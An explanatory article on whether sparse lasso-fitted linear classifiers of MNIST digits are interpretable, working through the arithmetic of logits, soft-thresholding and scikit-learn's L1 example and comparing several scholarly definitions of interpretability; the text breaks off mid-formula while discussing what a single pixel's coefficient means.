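# Interpretability of image classifiers and the meaning of single-pixel coefficients

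## How does a sparse linear model classify an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a list of animals. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture got its label. Interpretability research tries to make such decisions understandable to people. One long-standing proposal is to use a simpler model, such as a linear classifier, which attaches a single number, called a coefficient, to each pixel. A fitting method called the lasso sets most of these coefficients to exactly zero. The result looks like an easy-to-read list of the couple of hundred pixels that count towards a "7" and how much each one counts.

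Whether that reading is right depends on what one wanted to know. A short list of pixels with their coefficients is enough to establish what the model computes, but it can badly mislead readers about which pixels are associated with the class in the data, and about what a person can understand from the list or do with it. The model's arithmetic, which is simple enough to follow by hand, shows why.

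### An image as a list of numbers

MNIST is a standard collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink). A linear classifier receives only the list of 784 numbers obtained by reading the grid row by row. If someone shuffled the 784 positions in the same way in every picture, no person could recognise a digit, but a linear classifier could do exactly as well as before, because its formula doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours.

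For each class the formula is one weighted sum:

> z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

Here x₁ to x₇₈₄ are the pixel values, w₁ to w₇₈₄ are the class's pixel coefficients, and b is a constant called the intercept. The result z is the class's raw score, or logit. The classifier computes one such sum for each of the ten digits, each with its own 784 coefficients and intercept, and picks the digit with the highest logit.

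Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, gives a toy example with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes, cat, dog and ship. The cat coefficients are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the intercept is 1.1, so the cat logit is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. Calculated the same way, the dog logit is 437.9 and the ship logit is 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95, which omits the ship intercept of −1.2). The toy classifier therefore classifies the image as a dog, the class with the highest logit.

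Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The model turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

> p(class k) = exp(z of class k) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to a pixel's coefficient in all ten classes would therefore leave every prediction unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine which of these versions of the model to use. According to its *Linear Models* user guide, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, still keeps a full set of coefficients for every class in order to treat the classes alike. The penalty then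 determines which of the equivalent versions is selected.

### Why the lasso gives exact zeros

Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients so that the correct class gets a high probability on the training images. The usual measure of failure is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. The lasso for logistic models adds a charge for the coefficients themselves and minimises the total:

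> average log loss + λ × (sum of |w| over all pixels and all classes)

Whoever fits the model chooses the number λ (lambda), which sets the strength of the penalty on every coefficient except the intercepts. Ridge regression, an older alternative, uses ½w² in place of |w|. Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996 in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. He credited ridge with stability but objected that it sets no coefficient to zero and so "does not give an easily interpretable model". He meant the lasso to combine the strengths of ridge with those of subset selection, which keeps some inputs and discards the rest.

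To see where the zeros come from, take a single coefficient w and suppose that without any penalty the best value for it would be a. Near that value the loss behaves like a parabola, so the lasso has to minimise

> ½(w − a)² + λ|w|

If w is positive, the slope of this expression is w − a + λ, which is zero at w = a − λ. That solution only makes sense if a is larger than λ, since otherwise w would not be positive after all. The mirror-image argument gives w = a + λ when a lies below −λ. For every a between −λ and λ neither solution exists and the minimum sits at w = 0 exactly. Statisticians call this rule soft-thresholding: move a towards zero by λ, and stop at zero if it gets there. With the ridge penalty the same calculation gives w = a / (1 + λ), which shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion and reaches zero only if a was zero already. With λ = 0.5 the two rules give:

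| Best value without a penalty | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.07 |

Ridge penalizes the square of each coefficient, so moving a coefficient slightly away from zero adds almost no penalty. Under the lasso, the penalty is proportional to the coefficient's absolute value and grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is. A lasso coefficient therefore leaves zero only if the first small step reduces the training loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

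The log loss is not really a parabola, but the condition for a zero carries over. Take one pixel and one class. For each training image, let x be the pixel's value, let y be 1 if the image belongs to the class and 0 if not, and let p be the probability the model gives to that class. Then y − p is the model's error on that image. At the optimum the coefficient can be zero only if

> the average of x × (y − p) over the training images lies between −λ and λ

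and for every coefficient that is not zero the average equals λ or −λ exactly. So what the lasso tests is how strongly a pixel goes along with the errors that the rest of the model still makes. Ridge has a condition of the same form, in which the average must equal λw, and a coefficient of zero then requires an average of exactly zero, which real data hardly ever deliver. The error y − p depends on all the other pixels in the model, and a pixel can therefore fail the lasso's test merely because a correlated neighbour has already done its work.

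### The scikit-learn digit example

A short script from scikit-learn's documentation is a fair example of what people mean by an interpretable linear image classifier. Mensch's *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1* trains on 5,000 MNIST images and tests on 10,000 others ("L1" is the technical name of the lasso penalty). It first standardises each pixel by subtracting the pixel's average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. The penalty depends only on the size of the coefficients, and the size a coefficient needs depends on the scale of its input, so inputs on different scales would be penalised unevenly. Pixels already share a unit, though, so standardising them is optional, and it can produce extreme values. A pixel near the edge that has ink in only a few images has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the pixel's values in those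 images very large.

scikit-learn does not ask for λ directly. It asks for a number C, which works the other way round (a larger C means a weaker penalty), and λ equals 1 divided by C times the number of training images. Mensch sets C to 50/5,000, or 0.01, which makes λ = 0.02. One can get a feeling for how strict that is. Before any pixel has entered the model, the average in the zero condition is just the covariance between a standardised pixel and membership of the class. For a class that holds a tenth of the images, a covariance of 0.02 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. That is a low bar, and it becomes harder to clear only as other pixels enter and the errors shrink.

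The model takes a few seconds to fit. It classifies 8,253 of the 10,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 0.8253, and 74.57% of its coefficients are exactly zero. Ten classes with 784 pixels each make 7,840 coefficients, of which about 1,994 are not zero, or about 199 per class. The model as a whole does not necessarily ignore three quarters of the image, because each digit has its own selection of pixels, and the 1,994 coefficients could sit on as few as 200 pixels or be scattered over most of the picture.

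Finally, the script draws ten weight images, one per digit, by placing each coefficient at its pixel's position in the 28 by 28 grid. White marks a zero, blue a positive coefficient and red a negative one, and all ten images share a colour scale. The reader is supposed to interpret these images. Mensch describes the weight vectors as "sparse and therefore more easily interpretable", but he infers this from the number of zeros alone, and the claim needs testing. He also concedes that the accuracy is significantly below what a linear model with a squared penalty or a multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, can reach on the same data. The comparison with the squared penalty is more telling because that model is also linear and has one coefficient per pixel, so it shows that sparsity reduces accuracy at these settings.

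The figure of 74.57% overstates the lasso's effect, because some of the zeros come from MNIST's empty margins. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, and some pixels near the border have the same value in every training image. After standardising, such a pixel is 0 in every image, so its coefficient cannot alter any score and the loss is flat in that direction. LMU Munich's lecture slides *Soft-thresholding and lasso (Deep-Dive)* cover this case, in which any positive penalty makes the coefficient exactly zero. Ridge would do the same, and a solver with no penalty would also leave the coefficient at zero if it started there, since nothing would move it.

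The zero condition above holds at the true minimum, but the script stops before reaching it. The script uses an algorithm named SAGA, which runs through the training images one at a time and adjusts the coefficients after each. According to scikit-learn's *Solvers for Ridge and LogisticRegression using SAG algorithm*, the run ends when the largest change in any coefficient, divided by the largest coefficient, falls below a tolerance. Mensch sets the tolerance to 0.1 for speed, while the default in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic* is 0.0001. A small change between passes is also only indirect evidence that the algorithm has reached the minimum. In the scikit-learn mailing list thread *logistic regression results are not stable between solvers*, a user reported that SAGA had given no warning and that the problem showed only when they compared several solvers.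 The reply confirmed that SAGA stops based on the size of the weight change and suggested computing a proper check of the optimum at the end. A rough answer may be good enough for prediction, but it is a weaker basis for claims about which pixels the lasso selects, because some coefficients that are zero when the run stops would not be zero at the optimum, or the reverse.

The number of non-zero coefficients also varies from run to run. The script sets no random seed for the split into training and test images, so each run trains on a different 5,000. The copy in the library's development documentation, scikit-learn's *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1*, shows 80.33% zeros and an accuracy of 0.8212, while an older edition from scikit-learn shows 79.95% and 0.8322. The newer code sets the penalty through a renamed option, which the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version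 1.8* (2025) describe as equivalent to the old one. The same recipe has left about 1,540 non-zero coefficients in one run and about 1,990 in another, at nearly the same accuracy, though changes in the software may account for part of that gap. So if one run suggests that the digit 3 "depends on these 199 pixels", a rerun can produce a noticeably different number.

### How a deep network differs

A deep network ends like the model above, with a weighted sum per class followed by softmax, but the inputs to that sum are different. Lecture slides by Batra show multi-class logistic regression, which connects the pixels directly to the softmax step, beside AlexNet, the 2012 network that did much to start the current era of image recognition. AlexNet first passes the image through five convolutional layers, each of which slides small learned filters across the previous layer's output, and then through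 two layers of 4,096 units each. Every layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function, without which the whole stack would reduce to a single linear classifier. The final layer multiplies the last 4,096 numbers by coefficients to get a logit for each of 1,000 classes. Those 4,096 numbers are features the network learned during training, and each can depend on many pixels at once, in a way that changes from image to image. The final coefficients can still be read, but they apply to these features rather than to individual pixels, so they cannot be displayed as a weight image.

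## What do people mean by an interpretable image classifier?

Researchers use "interpretable" in several senses, and the sparse MNIST model does well on some and badly on others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he asked that every such claim begin with a definition. He argued that people want interpretable models because test scores don't measure everything they care about, such as whether a model's decisions are fair or whether it will still work when conditions change.

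Zachary Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" separates two broad meanings of interpretability. A model can be transparent, so that a person understands how it works, or it can come with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training to account for a prediction. Transparency can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or the algorithm that trains it (algorithmic transparency).

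### Can a person run the model?

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step from an input and the model's parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. He mentions the lasso here, since a sparse linear model requires less calculation than a dense one.

At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about five and a half hours to multiply one image's pixels by the MNIST model's roughly 1,994 non-zero coefficients, or almost 22 hours if none were zero. The work would be shorter if the person first folded the standardisation of the pixels into the coefficients and intercepts, because pixels without ink would then contribute nothing and could be skipped. Lipton admits that what counts as a reasonable time is partly subjective. But the strictest version of the test he describes requires a person to contemplate the entire model at once, which nobody can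 do with two thousand numbers.

A model can also be large yet need few steps per prediction. A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a balanced tree with 2,000 end points needs only about eleven of them per image. A linear model, by contrast, uses every pixel selected for a class to compute that class's sum. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

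### Do the parts mean anything?

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The MNIST model's calculations meet this standard because they are multiplications and additions. The inputs are harder to judge, because a pixel value has a plain physical meaning, the amount of ink at one place, but that meaning has little to do with whether the digit is a 7. Lipton objects to anonymous or heavily engineered features. He treats raw inputs as intuitively meaningful, which seems right for a whole image but doubtful for a single pixel.

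He recounts a medical case that shows why meaningful inputs are useful. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Any doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" will ask why, but hardly anyone would notice if the coefficient of the pixel in row 9, column 14 had the wrong sign.

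Even a meaningful input can have a coefficient that changes when other inputs are added or removed. Lipton gives the example of a flu-risk model in which the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In the MNIST model, each pixel's coefficient likewise describes its role alongside the other pixels that the lasso selects.

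Lipton argues against calling linear models interpretable by default. A linear model is not simulatable if it has very many inputs, and it is not decomposable if those inputs are heavily engineered. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks. One could probably make the MNIST model more accurate by giving it measurements of loops and strokes instead of raw pixels, but then someone would have to explain how a program obtains those measurements. Lipton grants that linear models have the better track record in studying the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

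### Do we understand the fitting, and does the model need a separate explanation?

Linear models do best on algorithmic transparency. Lipton points out that we know the shape of their error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. The lasso for logistic models keeps most of these advantages. The sum of its log loss and penalty is convex (bowl-shaped), so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

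It is less certain that the lasso has a unique solution. If two pixels had identical values in every training image, moving part of a coefficient from one to the other would change neither the loss nor the penalty, so the data could not determine which pixel to use. The scikit-learn script also stops before it reaches the minimum. The MNIST model therefore passes this test with a reservation. Passing means that someone can understand exactly how the lasso chooses pixels, but they may still not know why it chose a particular one.

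Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, comparisons with similar examples, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to one prediction. Lipton also counts people's explanations of their own decisions as post-hoc, because people may decide by one process and explain the decision by a quite different one. The sparse model hardly needs a post-hoc explanation, because its weighted sum already accounts for the whole logit.

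For some purposes deep networks have the advantage, because people can visualise, describe and cluster the representations these networks learn. Lipton also warns that developers can tune a post-hoc explanation until it sounds plausible, and he asks anyone who offers one to state its purpose and show that the explanation serves it. The weight images in the scikit-learn example show the model's actual coefficients, so they are not post-hoc in his sense. They would still not meet his demand, because the only purpose given for them in the script is that they are easier to interpret.

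### Does sparsity help when the inputs are pixels?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability depends on the domain and that no single definition covers every domain. She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. She contrasts such models with black boxes that are explained afterwards. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. The coefficients of the sparse MNIST model are faithful in this sense.

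She also gives the usual argument for sparsity, that people can handle only about five to nine items at once. A sparse model lets them see how its few variables act together. One of her examples is a scoring system that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It is a linear model with five terms, and its coefficients are all 1 or −1. The sum for one digit in the MNIST model has the same form but about 199 terms, some 22 times the upper limit of nine.

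For images, though, Rudin rejects the argument, writing that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". A lasso with a penalty strong enough to leave seven pixels instead of 199 would still be open to her objection. She doesn't spell out why, but she prefers neural networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes, which suggests a reason. Experts explain how they recognised something in a picture by pointing to parts of it and saying why those parts matter, and seven scattered pixels don't form such a part.

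Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the domain-specific view into a general formula. Whoever fits the model minimises

> average loss + C × interpretability penalty

possibly with further constraints, and chooses the penalty to suit the domain. (This C plays the part of λ in the lasso, not of scikit-learn's C.) The lasso is one case of the formula. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that a small value of the penalty makes a model easier to understand. The paper treats sparsity as usually part of interpretability for tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as age, and as generally not part of it for natural images. It asks the reader whether a classifier of natural images would seem interpretable if it used only a few pixels. The expected answer is plainly no.

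In a photograph the object can be anywhere, at any size and in any light, so the same pixel can show an ear in one picture and a sofa in the next. MNIST digits are centred and roughly the same size, so a pixel keeps roughly the same role from image to image. The centre of the frame is usually empty in a 0 and inked in a 1 or an 8. Ink there is by itself evidence against a 0, so Rudin and colleagues' claim that a single pixel is not useful on its own is too strong for digits. Their question about a few pixels concerns natural images and does not address digits.

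A picture may also help with the limit on how many items a person can hold in mind. If the 199 coefficients of a digit formed three clear strokes, a viewer would have only three things to remember. The lasso does not favour strokes, because its penalty adds up the coefficients one by one and is the same whether they form a stroke or are scattered over the image. A defence of sparsity for digits therefore has to rest on the weight images that the lasso actually produces. Sparsity reduced accuracy in this example, which is consistent with the view of Rudin and colleagues. They deny any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability but accept that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy.

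### Does a simple formula bring understanding?

The philosopher Tim Räz accepts much of Lipton's criticism but thinks it conflates understanding a model with using the model to understand the world. In *ML interpretability* (2024), Räz studies only how far a person can grasp the function that a trained model computes, whatever its relation to the world. Lipton's flu example then falls outside the question, because the shifting coefficient is a problem for learning about vaccination but not for understanding what the model does.

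On this narrower question, linear models have advantages. Each input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs, and a given change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so knowing how the function behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves at every point. Räz nevertheless treats interpretability as a matter of degree, with linear models becoming less interpretable as the number of inputs grows. He mentions the lasso as a way to recover some of that interpretability.

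He considers only models that output a number, but a classifier also converts its outputs into probabilities. The logits of the MNIST model have all the properties he lists, but its probabilities do not have them all. For example, a darker pixel might raise the logit for 7 by 1, whatever the other pixels are, and leave the other nine logits unchanged. If the probability of a 7 was 0.5, it would rise to 0.73, but if it was 0.99, it would rise only to about 0.996. The pixel's effect on the probability therefore depends on all the other pixels.

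Räz's paper is subtitled "Simple isn't easy", and part of the difficulty is that people grasp different simple models in different ways. They follow a linear model through its formula and a decision tree through the way it divides up the inputs. Räz names four things that affect how well a person can grasp a model: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how curved its response to one input is, and how much the inputs interact. The logits of the sparse pixel model have no curves and no interactions, which is the best possible result on those two factors. Its 784 inputs make it harder to grasp, and its size is neither especially good nor especially bad. Räz sees no general way to combine the four into a single degree of interpretability.

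Scientists who use machine learning to find equations in data have had a similar argument. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, tabulated what 16 works in this field meant by interpretability. All 16 relied on sparsity, in the sense of a short formula, and only two also asked whether the terms had a known physical mechanism. Against this they offer a thought experiment about a beam that bends under a force F. A fitting method returns the displacement

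> u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam stiffening. If F instead stood for hours of study and u for a test result relative to the average, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what its terms represent. The engineer can interpret the equation only because she already knows about beams. Kepler's laws of planetary motion were also compact and accurate, but no one could say why they held until Newton derived them some 70 years later.

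Rowan and Doostan therefore call a scientific model interpretable only if it follows from basic physical principles or is an empirical component of a model that does. They don't apply this standard to image classifiers, and it would be odd to, since no law of nature determines the shape of a 7. But their point about background knowledge also applies to classifiers. A negative coefficient at the centre of the weight image for 0 makes sense to anyone who knows that a 0 has a hole in the middle, but no such knowledge helps explain one near the lower left corner, however few other coefficients the model has.

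### Formal tests or better decisions?

Two position papers from 2026 both want interpretability to be "actionable", but they mean different things by it. For Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a definition is actionable if one can test a model against it and design models to satisfy it. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a change of description, and a model must meet all four:

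- Inference equivariance: a user can correctly predict the model's output.
- Information invariance: the model keeps the information that the task needs and discards the rest.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean the same to the model's user as they do in the model.
- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the user can reason about, such as a linear one.

The sparse pixel model meets the condition on structure for any user who is comfortable with weighted sums. Such a user can also predict the output in principle, given a few hours. Without a known formula, one would have to compare predictions case by case, and black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels already come in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ versions. (The paper puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is wrong by a wide margin, but it is still far too many to check.)

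It is doubtful whether the model meets the condition on information. Barbiero and colleagues list feature selection, which the lasso does, among the ways to meet it. But the loss of accuracy suggests that the lasso also removed useful pixels, and the paper's example of an irrelevant detail is the intensity of an individual pixel when the task is to tell cats from dogs. The model clearly fails the condition on concepts. Linear models are additive, and the paper says that this condition explains why people tend to regard decision trees and additive models as uninterpretable when the inputs are individual pixels.

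This gives a firm verdict, but it depends on which concepts the user has and which kinds of model the user can reason about. Somebody has to specify both, because the formalism takes them as given. If a user's vocabulary included "ink in the centre of the frame", a few of the pixels would come close to being concepts. The paper also calls it a hypothesis that four conditions suffice.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability research. They rate work by how concretely it describes the action and how well it has shown that the action helps. They offer this as a standard for judging research and don't claim that it defines interpretability. In one of their examples, a radiologist needs to know whether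 a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, "not which pixels activate".

The scikit-learn example proposes no action, so it scores low on both scales. A sparse pixel model is still useful for checking whether a pixel can affect predictions. If a pixel's coefficient is zero in all ten classes, changing that pixel cannot change any prediction. Someone worried that a scanner left a mark in one corner of the images could look up the coefficients there and know for certain whether the model could use the mark. This would help them make a decision about the data without interpreting the other pixels. Orgad and colleagues add that explanations should be stable, but the number of selected pixels in the MNIST model changes noticeably from run to run.

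### What people did with a transparent model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether readable models help people. They ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in all, 1,250 of them in the first. They pre-registered the experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before they collected the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw a black box. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

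For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict. Then they saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, so a small transparent model was easier to simulate. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when those predictions were good. When the model made a large mistake on an apartment with an unusual combination of features, participants who could see the coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting it than those who saw a black box. The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload, because the coefficients took up attention that participants could have spent on the unusual apartment.

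The study used tabular data, so it is not direct evidence about images, but there is little reason to expect people to understand a model of pixels more easily. The study's larger model had eight inputs, each with an everyday meaning such as the number of bathrooms, while the MNIST model has about 199 per digit, and none of them has a name. A similar experiment on MNIST would have to judge participants' understanding only by the 1,747 test images that the model gets wrong. On the other images, roughly 82.5% of the test set, participants could match the model's output by ignoring the coefficients and naming the digit.

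The table applies each meaning to the sparse pixel model.

| Meaning of "interpretable" | Question asked | Verdict on the sparse pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | Can a person run the whole model in reasonable time? | On paper, in hours; not in the head |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Does each input, coefficient and step have an intuitive meaning? | The steps do; most single pixels do not |
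| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | Do we understand the fitting procedure? | Yes, if the solver runs to the minimum |
| Post-hoc explanation (Lipton) | Does a separate account of a prediction serve a stated purpose? | Hardly needed, since the products add up to the logit |
| Fit to the domain (Rudin) | Does the model's form help people in this field? | No for photographs; open for centred digits |
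| Grasp of the function (Räz) | Can a person see how the output depends on the inputs? | Partly: a simple form, but too many terms |
| Link to known principles (Rowan and Doostan) | Does background knowledge account for each term? | For a few pixels, such as the centre of a 0 |
| Four symmetries (Barbiero and colleagues) | Does the model meet all four formal conditions? | No; pixels are not concepts |
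| Actionability (Orgad and colleagues) | Does the finding change a decision? | It could, for checks on ignored pixels; the example proposes none |

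## What does the coefficient of one pixel say?

A pixel's coefficient is the amount by which a class's logit changes when the pixel's value rises by one unit and every other pixel stays the same. This meaning is exact, even though most single pixels have no intuitive meaning themselves. In Mensch's model, one unit is one standard deviation of the pixel, because the script standardises the pixels before fitting.

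Suppose a pixel has a coefficient of 0.20 for the digit 7 and a standard deviation of 100 grey levels. Each grey level then adds 0.002 to the logit, and going from no ink (0) to full ink (255) adds 0.51. If the digit 1 has a coefficient of zero at the same pixel, its logit doesn't change, and the odds of a 7 against a 1 grow by a factor of e^0.51, or about 1.67. Odds of 3 to 1 would become about 5 to 1. The factor is the same whatever the other 783 pixels contain. If the logit for 7 is more than 0.51 above the logit for 1, changing this pixel alone can't reverse their order.

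All of this is true of the model. It doesn't follow that ink at this spot is a sign of a 7, or that the digit doesn't depend on a pixel whose coefficient is zero, though people usually want to draw conclusions like these.

### Holding the other pixels fixed

Statisticians call the reading above conditional, because it holds the other inputs constant. A marginal reading compares images that have ink at the pixel with images that don't, and lets the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The two readings can have opposite signs. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* demonstrates this with 534 records from a 1985 wage survey. Wages rise with age in a simple plot, but in a linear model that also includes education and work experience, the coefficient of age is −0.031 per year.

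A possible explanation is visible in the five records that scikit-learn prints, where experience always equals age minus years of education minus 6. If that holds for the whole survey, nobody in it can be a year older than someone else with the same education and experience. The negative coefficient for age is calculated correctly, but it describes that impossible difference. Someone a year older with the same education also has a year more experience, which has a coefficient of 0.035, so the two effects nearly cancel and the predicted wage goes up by about 1%. (The guide reads the coefficients as dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so they describe proportional changes.)

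Pixels constrain each other in a similar way. A pen stroke is usually more than one pixel wide, so ink at one pixel nearly always comes with ink at some of its neighbours. The preparation of the MNIST images added further links between pixels. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that the original images were pure black and white. A program resized each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced the grey levels, and then placed the digit's centre of mass at the centre of the 28 by 28 frame. If a writer adds a stroke six pixels from the centre of mass and increases the digit's ink by a fifth, the centre of mass moves by 0.2 × 6 / 1.2 = 1 pixel, and the program shifts the entire digit by one pixel to compensate. A local change in the handwriting can therefore alter pixels all over the image.

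The effect of such a change is the sum of all the affected pixels' contributions, so one coefficient is a poor guide to it. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have coefficients of 0.20, −0.15 and −0.10, and each has a standard deviation of 100 grey levels. A stroke that raises all three from 0 to 255 changes the logit by 2.55 × (0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10), or about −0.13. It counts slightly against the class, although the largest coefficient is positive.

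A speck of dust on a scanner, a faulty sensor element or a deliberate edit to the file can change one pixel alone. The conditional reading is the right one for these cases, but it describes differences in handwriting much less well.

### A pixel is a place

Each coefficient applies to a fixed position in the image, whatever part of the digit appears there. If a 7 is moved three pixels to the right, its strokes land on pixels with different coefficients. Suppose a vertical stroke fills 15 pixels of a column where the coefficients average 0.10, and the move puts it in a column where they average −0.05. With the same standard deviation as before, the stroke's contribution falls from 3.8 to −1.9. This divides the class's odds relative to a class with zero coefficients in both columns by about 300, although the stroke's shape hasn't changed.

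MNIST's centred, similarly sized digits limit this problem, but their alignment isn't perfect, and a linear classifier depends on it. In the error rates collected by LeCun and colleagues, a linear classifier got 12.0% of the test images wrong, but only 8.4% after deskewing, which straightens slanted digits. Deskewing removed almost a third of the errors without changing which digit any image shows. Its main effect is to make corresponding strokes fall on the same pixels more often.

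The alignment also depends on the convention for centring each digit. LeCun and colleagues note that some methods, particularly those that compare images with templates, do better when digits are centred by bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains the digit) instead of by centre of mass. The same pixel can fall on different parts of a digit under the two conventions, so a coefficient fitted to one version of the data has no fixed meaning in the other.

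Photographs have no comparable alignment. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) notes that moving the camera changes every pixel. It also shows three altered copies of a portrait, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, that are all the same pixel distance from the original. A shift that hardly anyone would notice can therefore change the pixel values as much as covering part of the face, though the resulting change in the logit also depends on the coefficients.

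Brightness also makes coefficients hard to interpret. Johnson (2019) points out in *Linear Classifiers* that halving every pixel value halves every score, ignoring the intercepts. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 2 higher than the logit for "cat", which means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Halving the brightness of the same photograph would reduce the difference to 1 and the odds to about 2.7 to 1.

A pixel in a colour image has three coefficients per class, one each for its red, green and blue values, so the phrase "the coefficient of a pixel" is ambiguous. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values. Each coefficient is still exactly the change in the class score when its value rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, but it was fitted to everything that occupied that position in the training photographs, including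 ears, sofas and patches of sky.

### The same coefficient in different units

A coefficient's size depends on the unit of its input, so the darkest pixel in a weight image may look the most important without being so. The scikit-learn documentation recommends multiplying each raw coefficient by the standard deviation of its input before comparing. In the wage model, union membership has the largest raw coefficient, but after this correction age, experience and education have the most influence.

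The standardised coefficients of the MNIST model already include the correction. They measure how much the logit changes when a pixel varies by one standard deviation in the training set. The effect of a given amount of ink also depends on the size of that standard deviation, which might be 100 grey levels for one pixel and 10 for another near the edge of the digits. If both pixels had a coefficient of 0.20, they would have the same colour in the weight image, but full ink would add 0.51 to the logit at the first and 5.1 at the second.

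Rarely inked pixels take this to an extreme. If a pixel has the same amount of ink in m of N training images and none in the others, its standardised value in the inked images is

> √((N − m) / m)

If only one image out of 5,000 has ink at a pixel, the pixel's standardized value in that image is √4,999, or about 70.7, whether the ink is black or a barely visible grey. A coefficient of 0.05 then adds 3.5 to that image's logit. In the weight image, this pixel would look much paler than one with a coefficient of 0.20, but its effect is about seven times the 0.51 that full ink produced in the first example.

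The lasso gives some protection against this. A coefficient can be non-zero only if the average of the pixel's value times the model's error is at least λ in size, and Mensch's settings make λ = 0.02. For a pixel with ink in only one training image, this average is the error on that image divided by 70.7. The error is at most 1, so the average is at most 0.0141 and the coefficient must be zero at the optimum. With ink in three images, the average can reach 0.0245, so the pixel can enter the model if the errors on those images are large and have the same sign. Its standardised value in those images is still 40.8. A ridge penalty or a weaker lasso penalty would allow a non-zero coefficient even for a pixel with ink in one image. The script also stops before the optimum, so its coefficients may not follow the λ limit exactly.

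New images can produce still larger values. Suppose the ink in those three training images was only 10 grey levels. The pixel's standard deviation would be about 0.24, and a test image with full ink there would have a standardised value of about 1,040. A coefficient of 0.05 would then add 52 to the logit, which the rest of the image would be unlikely to outweigh. A pixel can move the logit by up to its standardised coefficient divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by 255, an amount that its colour in the weight image does not show.

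### A zero can mean "the middle class"

A logit has no effect by itself, because softmax compares it with the logits of the other classes. A positive coefficient therefore does not guarantee that ink makes the class more probable. For a small increase in one pixel, the probability of class k changes at the rate

> p(k) × (w(k) − w̄)

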